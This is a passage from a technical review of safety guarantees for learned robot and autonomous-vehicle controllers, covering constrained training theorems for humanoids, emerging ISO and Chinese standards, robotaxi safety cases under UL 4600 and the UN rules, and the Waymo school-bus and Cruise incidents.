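For the walking humanoid, a violation means the robot's base drops below 0.67 m, it leans more than 20° sideways or 29° forwards or backwards, or its centre of pressure leaves the area its feet span. Most of these are warning signs rather than falls. This matters because a policy exactly at the limit would have violations in 36 of the 360 ten-second episodes in an hour.

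Each round of training starts with an ordinary learning method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which proposes a change $\xi_{\text{PPO}}$ to the parameters. The algorithm then looks for the change $\xi$ closest to the proposal that satisfies

$$\alpha V + \nabla V^{\top}\xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le 0.$$

Here $\nabla V$ is the gradient, which gives the effect of each parameter on $V$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The parameters move by $\xi$ times a step size $h$. The first term allows more freedom when the policy is well below the limit. The second estimates how much the change would add to $V$, and the third restricts large changes because that estimate is unreliable for them.

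For example, suppose a policy has a single parameter, $\alpha = \beta = 1$, and $V$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of the parameter. The proposed PPO update is +0.3. If violations currently occur in 5% of episodes, $V$ is −0.05 and the largest permitted change is +0.09. If they occur in 15%, $V$ is +0.05 and the algorithm has to change the parameter by −0.11, opposite to the PPO update.

This is a safety filter for the training process. If no change satisfies the rule, the algorithm ignores the task and moves the parameters in the direction that reduces $V$.

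### How many rollouts the proof needs

The algorithm doesn't know $V$ or its gradient and has to estimate both from rollouts. Proposition 2 of the paper gives the number of independent rollouts needed for each update:

$$N \ge \max\left\{\frac{2B^2\ln(4/\bar\delta)}{\epsilon^2},\ \frac{2d\tilde B^2\ln(4d/\bar\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right\}.$$

$B$ is the largest value a single rollout can contribute to the estimate of $V$, and $\tilde B$ is the corresponding maximum for each component of the gradient. The policy has $d$ parameters, $\epsilon$ is the tolerated estimation error, and $\bar\delta$ is the chance that an update's error exceeds $\epsilon$.

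Set both bounds to 1, the tolerance to 0.01 and the failure chance to 0.0001. The first expression then gives

$$N \ge \frac{2 \times \ln 40{,}000}{0.01^2} \approx 212{,}000.$$

That covers only the value of $V$. For a policy with 100,000 parameters, the gradient needs

$$N \ge \frac{2 \times 100{,}000 \times \ln(4 \times 10^9)}{0.01^2} \approx 44 \text{ billion}.$$

Estimating the gradient takes far more rollouts because it has 100,000 components, each with its own error, and the proof requires their combined error to stay below 0.01. One update takes 44 billion rollouts, which at ten seconds each is about 14,000 years of simulated walking.

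In return, if training starts from a policy within the limit, then with probability at least $1 - K\bar\delta$ none of the policies over $K$ updates exceeds the limit by more than

$$\bar c = \zeta + \epsilon + \frac{(\sqrt{d}\,\tilde\zeta + \epsilon)^2}{2\alpha(\beta - Lh_{\max})}.$$

The symbols $\zeta$ and $\tilde\zeta$ bound the systematic errors, or biases, in the estimates of $V$ and of each gradient component. $L$ bounds how quickly the gradient can change, and $h_{\max}$ is the largest step size. If training starts from an unsafe policy, the excess shrinks towards the same level.

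The bound on the failure chance grows with the number of updates. Training in the walking experiment took about 8,000 updates, and $8{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 0.8$, so the guaranteed probability that the result holds would be only 20%. Raising it to 95% takes about 267,000 rollouts per update for the value of $V$ instead of 212,000. The increase is fairly small because the number of rollouts depends on the logarithm of the failure chance.

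### Results on the humanoid and the drone

Mestres and colleagues trained the G1 in simulation to walk, squat and crawl. Its base had to stay at least 0.4 m above the floor while it squatted, and its base and head had to stay below 0.2 m while it crawled. They trained with five random seeds and compared the results with those of plain PPO.

In all three tasks, the new method produced far fewer violations for the same task reward. Over time, its walking policy earned about as much reward as PPO's. For squatting, it was safer and performed better than constrained policy optimisation, an older method. Ordinary PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as the new method, but the right penalty varied greatly between tasks, and the researchers had no way to choose it in advance.

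They then ran policies on the real robots without further training. The G1 crawled and squatted within its height limits. The drone flew between target points and avoided obstacles, including two that approached it, without leaving its arena.

Mestres and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran on the real robots, so nobody can calculate a confidence bound like the ones for the manipulation robot. Even after 20 runs without a failure, a failure rate as high as 13.9% would still be plausible, which is above both limits used in training.

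### A robot that works without its proof

Mestres and colleagues openly list the assumptions that their experiments don't meet.

| What the theory assumes | What happened in the experiments |
|---|---|
| Enough independent rollouts for each update | 2,048 simulated humanoids for walking, 4,096 for squatting and crawling, and 8,192 drones |
| Steps no larger than the convergence result allows | Larger steps |
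| Known bounds on the bias of the estimates | No tight bounds for the estimation methods they used |
| The same safety limit throughout training | For crawling, the height limit dropped from 0.3 m to 0.2 m |
| Random actions that stay within a fixed range | Actions without such a range, though the researchers expect that adding a wide one would not affect performance |

The number of rollouts falls far short of what is needed. With unit bounds and the same failure chance, 2,048 independent rollouts give a tolerance of 0.10 for $V$, which is as large as the whole permitted violation rate. Each simulated humanoid also contributed only about half a second of motion per update, rather than a full ten-second episode.

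Meeting the rollout requirement would not be enough either. For the humanoid, $\alpha$ was 0.00002 and $\beta$ was 1, so the last term of $\bar c$ is at least 2.5 even with no bias and a tolerance of 0.01. Since no probability can exceed 1, this limit provides no guarantee. For the drone, $\alpha$ was 0.1 and the same term could be as small as 0.0005, but a bias of 0.001 in each of 100,000 gradient components raises it to at least 0.53, over ten times the drone's permitted violation rate.

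The training also enforced a weaker limit than the original one. An all-or-nothing signal for each episode tended to stall learning, so Mestres and colleagues instead limited a running total of violations in which each step counts 1% less than the one before. A violation at the end of a ten-second episode therefore counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. They prove a formula for how far this weakens the original limit, and with the humanoid's settings it turns the permitted 10% into about 300%.

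None of this shows that the robot is unsafe. Mestres and colleagues describe their guarantees as loose compared with the safety they saw in practice, as worst-case guarantees often are. But the good results can't be credited to the proof, because its conditions were false. The evidence that this G1 stays within its limits is the record of its runs, as it would be for a robot with no safety proof.

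The proof still helps the engineer who designs the training. It motivates an update rule that needs no penalty weight and did well in simulation. It also shows that theory and practice would be closer with more rollouts, which reduce random errors but not bias, or with a policy that has fewer parameters and so needs fewer rollouts. These are reasons to prefer the method, though PPO, which has no such theorem, did about as well when its penalty happened to be well chosen.

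Testing a finished policy directly takes far less computation. By the $3/n$ rule, 3,000 simulated episodes without a violation show, with 95% confidence, that violations occur in fewer than 0.1% of episodes. A computer that simulates 4,096 humanoids at once can run them in one batch of ten simulated seconds, however many parameters the policy has. If some episodes contain violations, the test still gives a bound on the violation rate.

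Proposition 2 also covers every intermediate policy. This would be valuable for a robot that learns on real floors, where each fall can break something, but collecting enough rollouts there is impractical. A single update needs 212,000 ten-second rollouts, which would take one robot over 24 days of uninterrupted running. A simulator makes that many rollouts practical, but intermediate policies can fall over there without harming anyone.

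Both the theorem and the direct test also apply to the simulator. Mestres and colleagues varied friction, pushes and sensor errors during training to prepare the policy for the real robot. This makes the policy more likely to work there, but the guarantee still assumes that real floors and motors behave like the simulated ones.

### Filtering where the humanoid walks

Another approach assumes the robot can keep its balance and filters only where it goes. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026), a thesis from Washington University in St. Louis, does this for the G1. The filter changes the commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, and the robot's own controller moves the legs. Like the four-legged robot's filter, it uses reachability, but it computes safety inside a learned model that predicts what the robot's sensors will detect next.

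Li compared filters that used a camera, a laser scanner or both. The filter that used both had the highest navigation success rate and the fewest collisions. Li fine-tuned the filters on recordings from physical demonstrations before testing them on the real robot, which had to avoid a blue bin about 25 cm in radius.

Leaving balance to another controller makes the filter's task much smaller, but it assumes that this controller, which the filter does not model, will keep the robot on its feet when the filter commands it to stand still. The filter also ran on a separate computer with a graphics card, so it stops protecting the robot from obstacles if the connection fails. Losing the connection should not make the robot fall, as it did with the early Digit, because the balance controller is on board.

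### What the standards ask about falls

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most deal with physical safety and fewer with standards, which lag behind the technology. There was no ISO safety standard for balancing robots in industry. The proposal for one, published by BSI, the British standards body, explains the gap. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes such robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 covers service robots but not industrial sites.

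The new standard is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It is a type C standard and was a committee draft in June 2026, the stage when national bodies comment on the text. It applies to robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have wheels or any number of legs. A second part will cover integrating the robots into workplaces. DIN's *Robotics* lists Part 1 as a planned European and German standard.

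The draft applies only where the public has no access or restricted access, so it excludes homes, shops and streets. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so a humanoid steered by remote control would be outside the standard even though it can fall with the same force.

The scope covers all significant hazards in intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but it sets no permissible rate of falls and doesn't mention learned control. This fits the working group's approach, which Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) describes from the inside. The group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. A manufacturer could then use a learned gait if it showed that the robot met the outcome, but "does not injure people by falling" is hard to test without an agreed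 number of hours, surfaces and shoves. Novanta, a component supplier, reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication around mid-2028.

IEEE's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) covers stability and human-robot interaction in separate chapters. This is sensible because a robot that detects everyone around it can still lose its balance and fall on someone.

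ISO 13482 comes closer to covering humanoids in homes. Its revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is a final draft awaiting formal approval. It sets safety requirements for physical contact between robots and people and adds information on functional safety. Under a companion document on test methods for the existing standard (ISO, 2020), manufacturers choose the tests and their settings based on their own risk assessments. Two makers of home humanoids could therefore test for falls with different pushes on different floors. Their evidence would follow a common method but use different values, as it does for self-driving cars under IEEE 3321.

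ISO 26264-1, the most specific project on learned control, sets requirements for the quality, security and privacy of humanoid robot datasets. MTA, a British manufacturing association, invited comments on it until December 2025. ISO intends the standard for training, validation and test data in industry, services and medicine. Good records would help an assessor check for distribution shift, for example by showing that the robot had never been trained on wet tiles, but they wouldn't show how often it slips on them.

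China plans far more documents. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the industry ministry opened a draft guideline for comment on 25 August. The guideline aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028, applied by more than 200 companies. They would cover terms, interfaces, capability tests, safety governance and unique identifiers, among other things. The ministry counted more than 400 Chinese humanoid models in July, so common test methods would help buyers even before anyone agreed on a safe rate of falls.

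In December, the ministry went further and proposed mandatory national standards. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a Xinhua report in Chinese, describes nine projects open for comment from 3 to 9 December, including one on ethical design and others on mechanical and electrical safety. The ethics project would require a robot to keep reminding people that it is a robot and to ask before close physical contact. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) also reports a one-click switch to turn off the robot's emotional features. The requirements for mechanical safety, where a rule on falls would most naturally belong, have yet to be written. If the ministry set a maximum fall rate or a standard shove, makers selling in China would have to comply, which an ISO standard alone can't require.

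### Working near people in the meantime

Until these standards are ready, the main protection is a barrier. Agility Robotics writes that every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers that separate it from employees whenever it could move into or fall on them. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the learned controller. If the barrier is strong enough and far enough away, the robot can fall without hitting anyone.

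Barriers are bulky, however. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), an Agility executive says that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls of 10 by 20 (presumably feet). In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. It uses new sensors and AI to detect people, and stops or sits down if necessary. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

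Kneeling is a better response than a power cut, but it takes time. Suppose a robot needs 0.3 s to detect a person and 1.5 s to kneel. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.9 m in those 1.8 s, and the robot's reach adds to the distance needed. If the person appears from behind a corner 1.5 m away, they arrive after 0.9 s, while the robot is still kneeling down. A site would have to keep the robot away from blind corners or slow it down near them, and somebody would have to measure how long kneeling takes with a full load.

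The response also depends on detecting the person. Agility's "safe human detection" function runs on an Nvidia computer inside the robot. If the detector is learned, it has the same weakness as the camera beside the factory arm. It could miss a crouching worker, and the robot then wouldn't kneel. A learned detector may also need an outside assessment under the EU Machinery Regulation. Agility wants AI safety standards to require measured performance, including how well the AI detects its own failures, and monitoring after deployment for conditions that developers didn't anticipate. Both would help, though monitoring can reveal a missed person only if something else records that the person was there.

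Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites by September, a lot for a humanoid. Even if no dangerous failures occurred in that time, the 95% upper confidence bound on the dangerous failure rate would be about 46 per million hours, whereas PL d requires fewer than one. The robots also worked behind barriers, so those hours include hardly any of the encounters with people that Digit 5 has to handle.

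## A robotaxi fleet approved on a safety case

Robotaxis carry passengers through ordinary traffic with nobody at the wheel and no barrier between the cars and other road users. No theorem covers a whole journey. A rule such as RSS can be used to prove properties of the gap to the car ahead, but a taxi also has to make way for fire engines, follow a police officer's gestures and let passengers out beside a cycle lane.

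Companies and regulators have therefore turned to the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A standard for safety cases specifies how the maker must argue and what the argument must cover, and leaves the rest to the maker.

### A fragment of a safety case

A safety case consists of claims, arguments, evidence and stated assumptions. In the invented fragment below, a robotaxi company argues that its cars stop for school buses that are flashing their red lights, as drivers in the United States generally have to.

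| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The taxi illegally passes a stopped school bus in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters |
| Argument | The cameras detect the bus and its lights, and the planner then keeps the taxi stopped until the lights go off |
| Evidence | 3,000 staged and simulated encounters without a violation |
| Assumption | Buses in service look and behave like those in the tests |

Unlike the conclusion of a proof, the claim could be false even if every line below it is true, because 3,000 clean encounters only make a low rate likely.

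*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) lists three sources of gaps in a safety case: weak evidence, claims that are not fully broken down into smaller ones, and assumptions that become false in service. The fragment has all three. The evidence is weak because, by the $3/n$ rule, 3,000 clean encounters support a rate of 1 in 1,000, and the claim would need 30,000. The claims are not fully broken down because they leave out the remote staff whom a taxi can ask for help when it is unsure what it sees. The assumption becomes false if the school district buys buses with a new kind of light.

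### What UL 4600 requires

UL, an American safety organisation, published UL 4600, the first dedicated standard for fully driverless vehicles, in April 2020. It is 281 pages long but does not prescribe sensors or a driving test. "We're not standardizing the product," said Philip Koopman, a critic of RSS, in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

Its core chapters set out what a safety case has to address in numbered clauses with more detailed prompts. Each prompt is labelled mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or a "pitfall". The topics include risk analysis, testing, data integrity and the vehicle's whole life cycle. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard defines no pass/fail criteria and sets no acceptable level of risk. Two companies could therefore both follow it even if one claimed 1 illegal pass in 10,000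 encounters and the other claimed 1 in 1,000.

UL 4600 also requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that a company keeps taking once the cars are in service. According to slides by Edge Case Research (2020), where Koopman was chief technology officer, these should show, among other things, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true. Safe Autonomy's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes leading indicators, such as how often one sensor fails to detect pedestrians, from lagging ones, such as the number of collisions.

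An indicator is most useful with a threshold that ties it to a particular claim. Suppose the fleet in the fragment meets 500 stopped school buses a day. At the claimed rate, it would pass one illegally every 20 days on average. The probability of four or more violations in 20 days would be only about 2%, so the company could set its alarm at four. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the fourth violation would come after eight days on average. The company would then know that something in the case was wrong, though not which assumption had failed.

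This works only if somebody counts the violations. A taxi that doesn't notice the flashing lights won't record that it ignored them.

More general indicators have a similar weakness. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises European Commission tests of some of these indicators on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is fairly good, but following distance would not flag a taxi that drives calmly past a school bus on an empty street, because the taxi is not close behind another vehicle.

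### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers had feared that vehicles developed for one market could be blocked from others. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two treaties.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, though not in countries that have objected or said they won't apply it yet. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. Each country then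 decides whether to put all, part or none of it into national law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. (NHTSA is the American road safety regulator.)

The rules place four main demands on the maker:

- **Safety management.** The maker runs a safety management system that covers development, production and operation, and auditors check it.
- **Credible testing.** The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the maker has to show that its simulators are good enough for the conclusions it draws from them.
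- **A safety case.** Claims, arguments and evidence have to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk.
- **Monitoring and reporting.** Once the cars are in service, the maker has to investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use them to revise its list of hazards.

A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

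The draft treats assumptions the same way. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, says the maker must describe the operational design domain, including geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The maker thus has to state many of its assumptions openly, but the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. The safety case must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, the same phrase that left two makers free to choose different braking limits under IEEE 2846.

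The main American carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), objected in its comments that the draft doesn't specify how many scenarios are enough. The system has to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", but the draft gives no measurements of such a driver.

Other clauses are absolute. The system's driving "shall not cause collisions", and it "shall comply with traffic rules". The first resembles the claim of RSS, but lacks the stated limits on braking and acceleration that RSS relies on. The Alliance considers the clause unachievable, because sensors can be blocked and stopping takes time. It would prefer to require only the absence of unreasonable risk, which is more realistic but harder to check.

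National authorities keep much of the work:

- They decide whether to run tests of their own to confirm the maker's results.
- An independent reviewer has to examine the safety case, but the Alliance notes that the draft doesn't specify whether this person may work for the maker.
- Requirements on the competence of approval authorities apply only to the authority that grants an approval, not to those that accept it, as the British delegate explained in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

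One country's careful review could therefore serve many others, and so could one country's careless review.

In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles and need no approval before sale. Sidley predicts that the country "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. China, by contrast, has issued a mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it came out on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. A Chinese delegate had described the national rules as based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

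The UN group has already listed problems for a second phase. British experts found that some requirements have no matching assessment, and vice versa. Japan raised the issue of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. The school-bus argument above has a detection step and a planning step, which a company can test separately. If one network does both, the company has little choice but to test the whole car in many more encounters.

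### Crash rates against human drivers

The main evidence that driverless taxis are safer than human drivers comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In 2025 its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, driven up to January of that year in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, with human driving in the same areas. The human rates came from police crash records and estimates of distance driven, and the comparison excluded motorways. The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Waymo's figures up to June 2025 cover 96 million miles and show 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 80% fewer with any injury.

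Differences this large are hard to explain away, but the comparison has limits. Human drivers don't report every minor crash, so the researchers had to estimate part of the human rate. Waymo chooses where and in what weather its taxis drive. Comparing crash rates within the same cities partly corrects for this, but taxis may still drive on different streets and at different hours from the average driver. The miles come from several versions of the software, with no guarantee that the next will do as well. The figures are also weak evidence about other companies' cars.

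Consumer Reports (2026) says every company should have to report the miles its automated systems drive, because crash counts alone can't show how safe a system is. Outside researchers could then compare crash rates for all fleets.

Comparing a fleet with human drivers is much harder for deaths than for injuries. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 57% chance of driving 56.7 million miles without a fatal crash. By the $3/n$ rule, a fleet must drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it is safer than human drivers. If it has one fatal crash, it needs about 470 million miles.

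The distance also depends on how much safer the fleet really is. The table shows how many miles give the company at least an 80% chance of proving its fleet safer at the same confidence level. The injury column assumes that human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles, a round number for illustration.

| True crash rate of the fleet | Miles needed for fatal crashes | Miles needed for injury crashes |
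|---|---|---|
| 80% below the human rate | 630 million | 3 million |
| 20% below the human rate | 14 billion | 72 million |

Each row depends on the number of crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance, about six for the first and 144 for the second. Fatal crashes are 200 times rarer than injury crashes in this example, so reaching the same number takes 200 times as many miles.

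Koopman and Widen argue that being safer on average is not enough, because a fleet with a low crash rate could still shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in ways that would count as negligent in a human.

### Taxis that passed school buses

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo taxi driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and the school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 cases of Waymo taxis illegally passing its buses (Michigan Public, 2025).

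On 5 November Waymo wrote to the district that software updates had resolved the issue. Five of the 19 violations happened after that letter, according to School Bus Fleet. The other 14 had occurred since the school year began in August, so the taxis committed roughly one violation a week before the letter and at least one a week after it. The count shows no sign of improvement, but nobody can rule one out without knowing how many buses the taxis met.

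Waymo announced a recall on 5 December that updated the software of 3,067 vehicles. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service around schools. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, and it said they continued "even after" the recall (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026).

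The violation of 12 January 2026 resulted from a remote assistant's mistake rather than a missed bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary account by US accident investigators, reports that the empty taxi approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out and children were boarding. Nobody was hurt.

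The taxi had done the difficult part correctly, but the remote assistant's answer was wrong. The invented fragment omits the assumption that this answer will be right. Suppose a taxi asks for help in 5% of its encounters with school buses, and assistants are wrong once in 100 answers. Those wrong answers alone would cause five violations per 10,000 encounters, five times the claimed limit, even if the software never made a mistake. Further training on pictures of buses wouldn't reduce these violations unless it made the taxi ask less often. Requiring the taxi to stay put whenever its own cameras still detect flashing lights might reduce them, though it would cause some needless waiting.

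Five human drivers also passed that bus, so a comparison with average drivers might have made the taxi look normal. Crash statistics would not have shown the problem either, because there was no crash. The violations were discovered because the buses had cameras that record passing vehicles, but no such cameras record most of the things a robotaxi can do wrong.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the investigators have since added an incident of 25 March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The UN group has also taken up remote support. A British paper from October 2026 suggests possible new requirements for what a car does when expected help doesn't arrive. Incorrect help, as in Austin, is arguably a harder problem, because the car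 has no obvious sign that something is wrong.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran her over before stopping. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

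Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had classified the crash as a side impact. After such a crash, the taxi was supposed to move out of traffic. That is often the right fallback, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. But it assumes that the car is still tracking the person or vehicle it hit. The taxi had lost track of the pedestrian, who was underneath it, and the safest action was to stay where it was.

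California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. The UN draft now requires a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs otherwise. The Alliance objects that such an agent may take a long time to arrive in much of the United States.

Stopping in place can also harm people. Koopman and Widen (2024) describe robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped when they couldn't handle a situation and held up emergency vehicles. In a safety case, a company can defend moving the car only by assuming that nobody is under it, and stopping only by assuming that nobody urgently needs to get past. The car then has to check the relevant assumption before it acts.

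An indicator would have helped far less at Cruise than in Austin. The school-bus violations in Austin were frequent and, luckily, harmless, so counting them could expose the problem before a child was hurt. At Cruise, the first known case was the injury, so preventing it would have required someone to consider beforehand that a person might be under the car.

Indicators also depend on honest reports. Cruise later admitted that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence the federal investigation. A UN-style duty to report serious events would require a company to give an account of them, but the regulator would still need access to the recorded data to check it. The UN rules also require cars to store safety-related driving data in a standard format.

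### One-sided arguments

A company writes a safety case to get permission to drive, so its engineers know the conclusion in advance. They tend to look for evidence that supports it and may stop once they have enough. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long criticised safety cases for this reason and argues that engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe.

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the safety case full of errors. He blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The people who wrote the safety case had treated it as paperwork that would confirm that belief.

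Consumer Reports sees the same danger for robotaxis, warning NHTSA that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with only the manufacturer deciding whether its car is safe enough. AAMVA (2026), the association of American licensing authorities, asked for third-party review, public summaries and regular updates based on on-road experience.

Supporters can reply that good practice already includes remedies. UL 4600 lists known mistakes as pitfalls, indicators can use events on the road to show that the company's claims are wrong, and the UN rules add audits and an independent reviewer. These are real improvements on the Nimrod's paperwork, but they are weakest where the company has overlooked something. An indicator has to measure the right thing, and a reviewer who examines only the claims in the document may never ask about what it leaves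 out, such as the remote assistant's answer.

An outside reviewer with time and access to the cars could do better, but the Alliance argues that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the UN rules. It wants companies to be allowed to use their own staff as reviewers, provided the reviewers are organisationally separate, and wants NHTSA to audit documents and concentrate on cars already in service. In Austin, however, oversight after deployment took months and two rounds of fixes, and children were crossing the road during that time.

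The Alliance also raises a problem that makes one-sidedness worse. In an American lawsuit, the injured party's lawyers can demand a company's internal safety analyses. A safety case that frankly lists its weak points helps reviewers and engineers, but it also gives those lawyers a list of risks the company knew about. The Alliance asks for legal protection so that lawyers can't use such analyses as admissions in court. This would encourage candour but could also deprive an injured person of the best evidence that the company knew of the danger. One compromise would protect the analysis only if the company had given it in full to an outside reviewer before the cars went into service.

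## Which assumptions recur, and whether they can be stated in one form

The table compares the seven cases by what makers share, or could share, from each part of a guarantee. The last column lists the assumption that failed or looked weakest in each case.

| Case | Form of the claim | List of assumptions | Numerical values | Evidence | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Shared | Shared | Walking speed shared, the rest per cell | Partly shared: stopping tests, performance levels | The sensor detects everyone who approaches |
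| Following car | Shared formula, which no standard requires | Shared for the scenarios in IEEE 2846 | Each maker's own | Partly shared method | The tyres grip the road as well as expected |
| Aircraft networks | Shared file formats and run-time roles | No common list | Specific to one aircraft | Draft process guidelines | The generated pictures cover what the camera will record |
| Four-legged robot | Shared by five controllers | Shared by five controllers | The robot measures its own disturbance bound | Simulated calibration and 100 filtered runs | Disturbances stay within the estimated bound |
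| Manipulation robot | Could be shared | Could be shared | Confidence level and number of trials could be shared | New trials for each policy and task | The test scenes represent customers' homes |
| Humanoid | No agreed claim about falls | No agreed list | No agreed fall rate | Each maker's own tests | Training used enough independent rollouts |
| Robotaxi fleet | Shared structure of the safety case | Each company writes its own | No common limits | Shared kinds of evidence, no required amounts | Remote assistants answer correctly |

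Makers agree most on the form of the claim and least on the numbers. They can easily adopt a common form because it doesn't fix any of the numbers. The clearest exception is the 1.6 m/s walking speed assumed for people near factory arms. A single number works there because people walk at much the same pace in every factory. A single figure for brakes, floors or camera images would be wrong for most of the machines it covered.

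The weak assumptions are more alike than the machines are. Most of these assumptions, and several others from the seven cases, are variants of the same five.

| Subject | A form that fits many robots | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | A quantity never goes beyond a bound $b$ | Braking of the arm, the cars and the taxiing aircraft; slip of the four-legged robot |
| Detection | The sensors never miss a person or obstacle for longer than $T$ seconds | Factory arm with a camera, following car, humanoid near people |
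| Resemblance | Conditions in use follow the same distribution as the data or tests | Taxiway pictures, simulated floor plans, test kitchens |
| Independence | One error doesn't make another more likely | Successive camera images, pairs of sensors, trials in one kitchen |
| Starting state | The robot starts in its safe set | Following car, four-legged robot |

A standard could adopt the middle column more or less as it is, but the assumptions would still need very different evidence. One weak stop refutes a bound on braking, and one recording of a worker who goes undetected for too long refutes the assumption about detection. Learned components depend heavily on the assumptions of resemblance and independence, which no single observation refutes, so an assessor needs a large sample to test them. For resemblance, the sample also has to come from places where the robot hasn't worked yet.

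Probabilistic claims can take a common form too. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, sum up a robot's long-run safety in one number, $\gamma$. The probability that a robot starting in state $x$ is still safe after many steps $t$ is roughly

$$\Pr(\text{safe until } t) \approx c\,\phi(x)\,\gamma^t,$$

where $\phi(x)$ rates the starting state, $c$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ is the same for every start. At 20 decisions a second, a robot with $\gamma = 0.999999$ fails about once in 14 hours, whether it is an arm or a cart. To match PL d, with less than one dangerous failure per million hours, $\gamma$ would have to be within about $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$ of 1. No feasible set of recordings could confirm that.

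Jang and colleagues learned these quantities from recorded runs and used them to choose safer actions for a real robot arm preparing food. The formula assumes that the robot's next action depends only on its current state and that conditions don't change over time. A household robot with paint left in its cloth violates the first assumption unless its state includes the paint.

### What a decade of papers assumes

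The seven cases are a small, hand-picked sample. Li and colleagues use a much broader sample of 104 papers, published between 2014 and 2024, on verification (43), control (36) and run-time assurance (25). These papers contain 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees for machines that combine software with physical parts.

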